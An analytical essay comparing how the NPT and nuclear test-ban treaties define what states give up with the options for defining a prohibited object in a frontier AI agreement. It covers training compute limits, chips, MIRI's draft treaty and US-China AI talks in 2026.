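# What a State Would Give Up: Defining the Prohibited Object in Nuclear and Frontier AI Agreements

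## What a nonproliferation bargain asks a state to forgo

In a nonproliferation agreement, most states promise to go without a dangerous technology and receive something in return. The best-known example is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. Researchers have since proposed similar agreements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models). Any such agreement needs a prohibited object, meaning the thing, event, ability or rate that a party promises to go without. The bomb was the obvious choice for the NPT. For AI there are at least five candidates, and no government has yet committed to any of them.

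### The exchange in the NPT

The NPT divides states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that condition: the United States, which first tested in 1945, the Soviet Union (1949, with Russia now in its place), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The definition doesn't name them, and in 1968 it didn't need to, because everyone knew which states had exploded a bomb. The date also closed the class permanently. India, which first tested in 1974 and has never joined the treaty, could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons.

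Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, from anyone. They also promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such devices, a phrase the treaty does not define, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their own devices but promise in Article I not to transfer any to anyone or help anyone else build them.

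In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get access to technology and a pledge on disarmament. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V, which dates from a time when engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear blasts, offers the benefits of peaceful explosions at a price that excludes the cost of research. In Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so how quickly it could then build a bomb matters a good deal to its neighbours.

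The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept its safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all their peaceful nuclear material. These states promise to forgo a device, but the inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium, which a state may lawfully own. They look for material that has gone missing from peaceful use, because by the time anyone finds a finished bomb, the check has failed. The object a state gives up can therefore differ from the object inspectors count, and an AI agreement may well need the same division.

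### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. A computation called a training run sets the weights, so engineers do not choose them by hand.

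Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights and feeds the network an enormous body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but it is still a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to high scores. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from post-training, so a limit that covered only pre-training would still allow substantial advances.

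All this produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file, suitable hardware and fairly ordinary software can run the model, which engineers call inference, or train it further. Running the model does not change its weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing, which is perhaps the sharpest physical difference between a model and a stock of plutonium.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications it takes. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

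training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to produce each guess and about four to work out the corrections. Training a network of 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not operations per second.

The speed comes from AI chips, processors that carry out many of these operations in parallel. The usual reference point is NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, a thousand would need about a month, and sixteen would need about five years. Very few firms can make such chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal notes that NVIDIA designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer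 TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This narrow supply chain makes chips the closest equivalent to uranium in AI for a drafter who wants something to count.

### Five candidates and five tests

A prohibition could apply at several points in this process. It could forbid training runs above a certain size, much as test-ban treaties forbid explosions. It could forbid possession of certain weights, which comes closest to forbidding possession of a bomb. It could forbid any model with a specified ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network unaided, however the model was produced. It could cap the number of chips or restrict where they are kept. Or it could leave all of these lawful and limit the rate of progress, so that models improve no faster than society can adjust to them.

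Which of these would make a good definition depends on what a definition has to do. Five requirements seem hard to give up.

1. The parties can recognise the object. Two governments that distrust each other should be able to look at the same facts and agree on whether someone has crossed the line. A nuclear bomb passes easily. Artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, does not, because there is no agreed way to establish that a given system qualifies.
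2. An inspector can check it before harm is done. This counts against abilities, which show up when someone tests a trained model. By then the weights exist, and a thief or a careless employee may already have copied them.
3. It tracks the danger. A limit on FLOP is a stand-in for what people actually fear, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.
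4. It spares civilian use. A power reactor is not a bomb, so the drafters of the NPT could forbid bombs and promise help with reactors in the same document. The model that finds flaws in a hospital's software in order to repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker.
5. It stays valid as technology changes. Governments have never had to amend the words "nuclear explosive device". A number ages faster. Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same amount of computation, so a ceiling that looks cautious on the day of signature may be lax a few years later.

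These requirements conflict. Restricting inputs such as chips and electricity gives early warning, but the earlier in production an agreement draws the line, the more harmless activity it catches. If it instead restricts only finished models with dangerous abilities, inspectors may arrive too late. The NPT eases this conflict by having states forgo the end product, nuclear explosives, while inspectors check material near the start of production. That works because every nuclear explosive needs uranium or plutonium in quantities that inspectors can weigh. Chips are also physical, but the same chip can be used for a forbidden training run or a permitted one, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at it.

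### The fullest draft so far

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most complete treaty text yet in November 2025. Its first article, which MIRI says it modelled on Article I of the NPT, forbids the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. Since an inspector could not recognise a superintelligence in time, the draft relies on numerical limits on computing. It forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be in declared facilities open to inspection. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient. The training limit is deliberately low because it is uncertain how much training would make a model dangerous. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more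 than 10^25 FLOP, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. The draft would therefore forbid anyone to repeat GPT-4's training run, which OpenAI completed years ago, but people could keep using existing AI.

When the NPT was concluded in 1968, the five nuclear powers gave up very little that they had. Under MIRI's draft, the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, would accept the same ceiling as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the draft's drawbacks. Like the NPT's 1967 cutoff, the draft would still favor states that moved early, because a country whose companies had already trained large models could keep running them while latecomers could not train their equals. It is unclear whether a leader would sign. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that bilateral limits on strategic arms have come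 about only between rough equals, or when the weaker side decided that it could not win. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to stretch a lead of six to twelve months to as much as two years before they negotiate with Beijing. The NPT is a partial counterexample, since nearly every state accepted its unequal terms, but it let the states that were ahead keep their advantage, while MIRI's draft would require the leader to stop extending its lead.

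### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The question of what an AI agreement would prohibit became practical in September 2026, when Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. At a meeting in New York before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The United States and China then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

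The U.S. and Chinese official statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz reported. In MIRI's draft, superintelligence does not yet exist and nobody may build it, whereas the White House's usage already includes every chatbot. A future promise to restrain "SI" could mean either, so the parties could sign it with different understandings of what it restricts.

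The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without discussing a specific definition.

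A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most concrete claim in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays from Reuters. He said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the same sentence that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover even the routing of a supply truck, while the second would leave many smaller strikes to machines. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Even if they had, such a rule would govern how a state uses AI and would not require either country to give up a training run, a model or a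 chip.

Neither the September sentences nor the Chinese account of November contains a prohibited object. Washington's own accord on super intelligence, dated 29 September, doesn't contain one either. Mahmood describes internal safety controls and external audits, with nothing that legally binds the signatories. The only precise line between the two countries is an export control that the United States imposes. According to AsiaOne, Bessent named NVIDIA's H200 as the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence. This shows that governments can draw a line by product name, but China has not agreed to give up anything under this one.

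MIRI expected states to take intermediate steps before a full treaty. It suggested that they first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel of September belongs among the early steps, when the two governments can still cooperate without agreeing on what either would give up.

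## Deciding what to define: "nuclear explosive device" and "manufacture" in the NPT

Unlike the statements from Washington and Beijing, the NPT has a prohibited object, the nuclear explosive device. The treaty doesn't define the device, but this has done little harm. Whether a state has a bomb is roughly a yes-or-no matter. But states also promise not to "manufacture" one, and manufacture is a process that starts years before anything could explode. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture" either, and governments were arguing about the term before they signed.

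### A device without a definition

Articles I and II apply to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Nuclear-weapon states may not even "assist, encourage, or induce" others to make them. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) describes how governments came to leave the phrase undefined. In March 1966 the American delegation to the eighteen-nation committee negotiating the treaty in Geneva proposed a draft that left a blank after the words "nuclear weapons". The delegates said that the treaty needed a definition and that experts could write it at a suitable time, but nobody ever filled in the blank.

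American officials explained the term in hearings before Congress instead. They said it meant bombs and warheads, including defensive ones such as those on anti-missile interceptors, but not the missiles or aircraft that carry them. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, added that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a nuclear weapon, since its reactor only drives the ship. The Soviet Union did not object to the American reading on missiles and aircraft, so the two main drafters had a working definition that they never wrote into the treaty. They may have preferred to leave it out. Shaker cites Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the US arms control agency, who thought a written definition might have drawn attention to a Soviet concession over American nuclear arrangements within NATO.

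Latin American governments had just shown that a definition was possible. Their Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from the region. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that also has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes the means of transport or propulsion if it is separable from the device.

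Shaker compares this wording with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, from which it seems to derive. The American statute defines a weapon by the device's principal purpose, while Article 5 defines it by the use the device is suited to. The Latin American negotiators had also tried a definition based on purpose. Their draft from the spring of 1966 covered devices intended for military use, so it let members develop peaceful nuclear explosives under certain arrangements, but the final text removed the reference to intention.

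The definition did not end the argument, because Article 18 of the same treaty lets members carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, provided that they respect the rest of the treaty, particularly Articles 1 and 5. Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua took this as permission to build such devices. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who was the treaty's chief architect, read it in nearly the opposite way. He argued that a state would first have to prove that its explosion did not require anything that met the Article 5 definition, and that since experts agreed nobody could yet do this, no member could make a nuclear explosive at all. Article 5 had been carefully drafted, but the exemption in Article 18 could still undo it, and the dispute lasted for years. Moscow was still insisting that peaceful explosions would violate the treaty when it ratified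 one of the treaty's protocols in 1979.

### Why peaceful explosives count

The NPT's drafters avoided this dispute by banning both nuclear weapons and devices for peaceful nuclear explosions. In August 1966 the United States told the Geneva committee that no country could learn to set off a nuclear blast for engineering purposes without also learning to set off a weapon. A year later Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts that included the words "other nuclear explosive devices". Shaker traces this wording to the 1963 test ban treaty, which forbids nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1962 the United States had wanted that treaty to allow peaceful explosions, with controls to distinguish them from weapon tests. The Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the negotiators banned peaceful explosions too.

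Brazil and India led the few states that objected to a similar ban in the NPT. Brazil's delegate said that his country would not acquire nuclear weapons but would keep the right to make nuclear explosives for large engineering projects. Brazil also compared the ban to asking peaceful countries to give up industrial dynamite. India's delegate said that Switzerland, which made no cars, would hardly sign away the right to make them.

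The complaint has some merit, since the nuclear powers were keeping for themselves a technology they described as useful. But the dynamite comparison leaves out how much damage one nuclear device can do if its owner decides to use it as a weapon. Only India supported Brazil's amendments in the Geneva committee. Japan and Italy accepted the ban on the understanding that it should lapse if technology ever made it possible to tell peaceful nuclear explosives from weapons. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, took much the same position on Tlatelolco, saying that its ban would hold unless someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, which nobody has done.

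On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it peaceful. India was outside the NPT, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not prohibit underground explosions whose debris stayed within the state's own territory. Membership of the IAEA did not forbid the test either (Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues, 2000, *PPNN Briefing Book*). The justification was old. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the Soviet delegate to the United Nations said that future explosions would "level mountains and move rivers" (Reynolds and Lee, 2013, *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974*).

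If India had been a non-nuclear-weapon party and the treaty had forbidden only weapons, the other members would have had to show what India meant to do with its next device, and India could have kept saying it was for digging canals. Under the actual wording, the explosion itself would have proved a violation. By also forbidding "other nuclear explosive devices", the drafters made the purpose of a device irrelevant, but they could not do the same for the work that leads up to it.

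### Where manufacture begins

The first Soviet draft of the treaty, from September 1965, forbade "preparation" for manufacture as well as manufacture. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, asked what that would mean. She described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs and said the committee had to choose the rung at which to block it. A ban on the last step alone would come very late. A ban that reached the early thinking of politicians and the laboratory work of scientists would be hard to enforce and unwelcome to most governments as an intrusion. She wondered whether there was a suitable rung somewhere in the middle. The final treaty forbids only "manufacture" and does not specify the stage at which it begins.

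Australia was unsure whether to sign the NPT and repeatedly asked what "manufacture" meant. Its diplomats' reports, which Reynolds and Lee have published, record much of what governments privately took the word to mean. The reports contain two readings. Under the narrow reading, only the final assembly of a device counts as manufacture, while the broader one also includes earlier steps if their purpose is a weapon.

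The West German ambassador held the narrow view, telling the Australians that any nuclear work short of assembly would be lawful, as Australia's Mission to the United Nations (1968) reported. Australia hoped he was right. Its ambassador, Shaw (1968), in *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*, reported telling American officials on 2 May that he understood the treaty to stop states from producing weapons, "not to stop them improving their capacity to do so". Canadian government lawyers were less certain. According to Bailey (1968), in *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*, they thought that where manufacture began was a question for technicians, and suspected the technicians would disagree.

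The United States and Britain preferred not to discuss the question in public. Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968) noted American warnings that a General Assembly debate on "manufacture" might damage Australia's own interests, and conceded in the same message that there was a "grey area". A British diplomat told Shaw (1968) more frankly that if governments talked about the matter too much, they might end up with a tighter definition than Britain wanted. The vagueness was therefore partly deliberate, and it allowed states that disagreed about which options to keep open to sign the same text.

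On 13 May, Washington told Australia in a written answer, which Shaw (1968) cabled home, that no general definition could deal with every case. A ban on all research that might contribute to a bomb would have held back civilian nuclear energy and been extremely hard to verify. But the Americans did not accept the narrow reading. Foster gave the Senate nearly the same text later that year. Under its central passage, which lawyers now call the Foster criterion, facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Foster's two examples of prohibited manufacture were building a prototype and producing components that could be relevant only to such a device. Placing an activity under safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not prove it lawful. Uranium enrichment, stocks of fissile material and plutonium-fuelled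 reactors would not in themselves violate Article II if they were for peaceful use and under safeguards.

The criterion combines two tests, and the second is easier to verify. The first is the purpose of a state's activity, which requires evidence about intentions. The second is whether a component has any use outside a nuclear explosive, which an engineer can often determine by examining it. When the second test gives a clear result, nobody needs documents or defectors to establish the state's purpose. But most steps toward a nuclear explosive involve things with more than one use.

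### How lawyers and governments have used the criterion

In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, discussed the testimony and cited the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat, who held that nobody had challenged the criterion. Italy, however, had challenged it in private. In July 1968 the Italian ambassador in Canberra asked Australia to help dissuade Washington from putting parts of the text before Congress. *Record by Booker of Meeting with Majoli* (Booker, 1968) records that Italy found no basis in any article of the treaty for a ban on components. Australia declined because it regarded the American statement as a protection for civilian work. Acton thinks that outsiders cannot determine a state's intent in practice, and he doubts that one paragraph of Senate testimony can settle a point of international law.

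Both doubts seem fair. Foster spoke for only one of the treaty's many parties. Still, his statement is the fullest account of "manufacture" that either of the treaty's main drafters gave at the time. An appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021) still reprinted his remarks as a guide to possible violations of Article II.

Some lawyers would go further than Foster. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) quotes Eldon Greenberg, who proposed a presumption of guilt. If an activity carries a great risk of proliferation, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be safeguarded with confidence, other states should presume that its purpose is a weapon. They would not have to establish the suspected state's intent, because that state must supply the civilian explanation. States would still have to argue over what counts as a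 reasonable justification, and a government that wants energy independence will judge that differently from its rivals.

No court or inspectorate makes the final decision on these questions. The Canadian lawyers of 1968 thought that where intent mattered, each party would have to decide for itself whether the conduct inspectors had revealed was a violation.

### Three cases

A state that enriches uranium under safeguards and has no weapon programme complies on either reading. Its enrichment plant can make material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel, but Article II does not prohibit the plant itself. Japan, Italy and West Germany all told Washington that the treaty must not hamper enrichment, and a German official thought that the treaty could not attract support under a stricter interpretation. Switzerland put a similar understanding in writing in 1967. Jonas and Braunstein argue that the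 drafters knew about enrichment and deliberately left it out, so that nuclear-weapon states could deny a right to it while others claimed one. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) likewise found that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to enrichment nor specifically prohibits it.

Iran's past weapons-related work is a harder case. The IAEA spent years asking about "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme, including alleged research on high explosives and computer modelling. Iran denied that it had worked on nuclear weapons and disputed some of the evidence. In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain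 skills and capabilities. The agency's board then closed its consideration of the matter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The board did not decide whether Iran had broken Article II.

On the narrow reading, Iran had not manufactured a device, because it had assembled nothing. Foster's general sentence suggests that it had, since it covers any activity whose purpose is to acquire a device. Yet both of his examples involve building something, and the United States had said that the treaty does not prohibit all research that might contribute to a bomb. These statements do not settle whether studies with a weapon purpose are prohibited. Such studies closely resemble the "preparation" that the Soviet draft named and the final text leaves out.

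The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that some negotiators and experts regretted this omission and wanted every non-nuclear-weapon state to renounce weapons science. They got part of what they wanted that July, when Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear agreement that barred Iran from a list of weapons-related activities, including research. Such a list is probably the clearest way to define which early steps toward a weapon are prohibited. But this one bound only Iran, and the agreement is effectively no longer in force.

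A state could keep every part of a bomb in storage, finished but unassembled. If only assembly counts as manufacture, the state would be in compliance until the day it chose to put the parts together, and by then other governments would have no time to react. That result is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the treaty. Under Foster's test on components, the state would have violated the treaty much earlier, when it made the first part that had no other use. This case is the best argument for the broader reading. The choice of reading matters more to a state's neighbours than to lawyers, because each further step towards a bomb that the treaty permits shortens the warning they would get.

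### Why the vague text has worked

The promise not to "manufacture" has meant something even though governments could not agree on a definition of the word, because three circumstances outside the treaty's text made up for much of what it left open.

In 1968 no delegate needed a definition to know what the treaty was about, because the parties all had the same object in mind. That shared understanding holds even in the bitterest disputes over Articles I and II. Hood (2026) describes the stationing of American weapons with NATO allies, and of Russian weapons in Belarus, as among the most divisive issues in the nuclear field. Governments argue about who controls these weapons, but nobody disputes that they are weapons.

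A nuclear explosion is also very hard to mistake for anything else. In 1974 other governments questioned India's label for its device but not that it had exploded. But a state can have the prohibited object without exploding one. South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s without a full test.

The third circumstance probably matters most from day to day. Inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium, so they don't have to decide what "manufacture" means. In both 2005 and June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, not with Article II.

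Counting also has limits. In 1968 a West German official calculated that the IAEA's then normal accounting error of 1 to 2 percent would, by 1980, amount to enough plutonium for several hundred weapons, although the Australians who reported this noted that most of it would be unsuitable. Counting also requires access. The IAEA has carried out almost no inspections in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and it can no longer verify the declared stocks at any of the country's declared nuclear facilities.

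A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would have none of this support. Negotiators would have no example to point to, and completing a dangerous model produces no physical signal that a foreign government could detect. An AI agreement would therefore have to spell out in its text much of what was clear from physics in the case of the NPT. Foster's test on components would be of limited help, because almost everything that goes into a dangerous model is also useful for a harmless one.

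### The objection from latency

Critics reply that the nuclear line was never that clear. They think the important thing is latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister whose UN resolutions led to the NPT, warned in 1959 that power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and that governments that owned them would find it hard to resist pressure at home to build a bomb. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) argues that the negotiators later made the problem worse by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy without settling whether it includes making nuclear explosive fuels, and by making the treaty relatively easy to leave.

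Australia saw at once that the NPT left room to work toward a bomb without manufacturing one. Some in its government wanted to keep the option of an Australian bomb, and Shaw asked American officials how far members could "legitimately advance their capability to produce nuclear weapons". Iran has since gone much further. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* calls it a "nuclear threshold state" that has the necessary technologies and enough highly enriched uranium to make several weapons if it is enriched a little more.

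The critics are right that a state can lawfully climb most of Myrdal's ladder. Of two states in full compliance, one may be ten years from a bomb and the other a few weeks. But this does not make the line itself unclear. Australia ratified the treaty in 1973 and never built a weapon, and even Iran Watch, which accuses Iran of decades of secret work in breach of its obligations, writes that Iran is not known to possess one. Outsiders can still tell which side of the line a threshold state is on, so long as they can see its material, but the NPT's wording gives them no assurance about how long it will stay there.

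## Banning an event: nuclear test explosions and AI training runs

A treaty can ban an activity without banning the technology it is used to develop. A state that accepts a nuclear test ban may keep its warheads and even build more, but it may not explode one to see whether the design works. The AI equivalent would be a ban on large training runs that let everyone keep the models they already have. Since 1963 governments have concluded three main test bans. The first restricted where explosions could take place, the second limited their size, and the third prohibited them entirely.

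### Limits on place and size

The 1963 treaty left underground tests lawful because the parties could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Violations of the ban it did impose were easy to recognise, because an explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect without having to measure the bomb. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons design, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing underground. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and most took place below ground.

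The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for their limit on AI training, and argue that numerical limits avoid the disputes that qualitative wording causes. But the two governments spent much of the 1980s arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

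The Americans could not visit the Soviet test site, so they had to infer the size of each explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. The relationship is roughly this:

seismic magnitude ≈ a + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. American scientists knew its value for Nevada, where they knew the yields of the tests. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave's energy than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers about 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada constant for a test in Kazakhstan would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three, so a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of more than 450.

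The Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, while many seismologists thought that the tests fell within the 150-kiloton limit once analysts corrected for geology. Both governments had always agreed on what 150 kilotons meant, but they lacked a shared way to measure it. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable buried close to the device. A 1990 protocol made such measurements part of the treaty, which took effect that December, a few weeks after the last Soviet test.

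### Zero yield

Article I of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", without mentioning place or size. Like the NPT, the treaty does not define its central term. *Article I*, the American government's commentary, explains that the United States thought a definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a more self-interested reason. At first, France, Russia, Britain and the United States all wanted enough ambiguity to continue very small tests.

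The nuclear powers could not agree on how large an explosion the test ban should allow. The United States wanted to allow yields up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, which it called zero. The figure came from American engineers, who considered a warhead safe if a sharp blow had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a larger yield. Britain favoured about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes, and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to name a figure, but other delegations thought it would want around 500 tonnes, nearly 300,000 times the American limit.

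In June 1995 the Pentagon, too, was pressing for an allowance of 500 tonnes. By then most states without nuclear weapons would not accept any allowance, and India proposed a definition that would have ruled one out. It covered any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing or assembling nuclear material. According to UNIDIR, it would have banned laboratory fusion research, which India wanted to pursue, and permitted peaceful nuclear explosions, which India opposed. Western diplomats derided the text, and nobody took up India's offer to revise it.

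France gave up its threshold on 10 August 1995, and President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day, as the Acronym Institute recorded. The negotiators then adopted wording Australia had borrowed from the 1963 treaty. The word "zero" does not appear in the article, so the zero-yield standard rests on the negotiating record, as the Arms Control Association notes. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) quotes the understanding, later published by the US State Department, that the treaty forbids any explosion that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

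In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If 100 fissions cause 90 more, and those cause 81, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 fissions in all. Physicists call this subcritical. If 100 fissions cause 110, the reaction is supercritical and keeps growing until the material blows itself apart. The treaty's "zero" bans any supercritical reaction but still allows atoms to split in subcritical ones.

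The test ban does not prohibit subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The United States held 28 of them between 1997 and August 2014 to study how plutonium behaves under pressure, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a background report for Congress. It also regards computer simulations and laser fusion as lawful. During the negotiations, Indonesia wanted to ban simulations too, and Germany and Sweden proposed banning direct preparations for a test. The other negotiators rejected the ban on preparations as too hard to define and too costly to verify, much as the NPT's drafters had dropped "preparation" thirty years earlier.

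### Accusations that nobody can settle

Zero yield is a clear physical limit, but it is hard to verify from outside. In a February statement, the treaty's organisation in Vienna said that the monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026). The Pentagon had wanted an allowance of that size. Smaller tests can still be useful. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), found that tests under 100 tonnes could help with warhead safety and simple low-yield designs, and that larger ones of up to a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion weapons.

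American suspicions have centred on this range. In a 2019 report, the State Department said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not conclude that it had broken the ban. The department went further on Russia, finding in its annual compliance reports that the country had conducted supercritical tests. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno recalled that finding in a speech on 6 February 2026, reported by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. He also accused China of exploding a device on 22 June 2020 and of having prepared for tests in the hundreds of tonnes.

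According to DiNanno, China hid its testing by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic waves. Liang reports that a cavity in rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne test could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The Vienna organisation recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at the time Washington named, but said they were far too weak for it to judge their cause from its own data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

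China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume testing. That reply was somewhat plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. His energy secretary soon explained that this did not include nuclear explosions. But on 17 February another official, Christopher Yeaw, indicated that the country was ready for low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). TASS reported that Yeaw also said both Russia and China had tested in recent years.

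Both governments deny the American claims, as Lederer noted in August (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), and as of October nobody had independently confirmed them. Russia's foreign ministry said on 24 September that Moscow still observes its voluntary moratorium (RT, *МИД*, 2026). Six days later the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (Singh, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blasts*, 2026).

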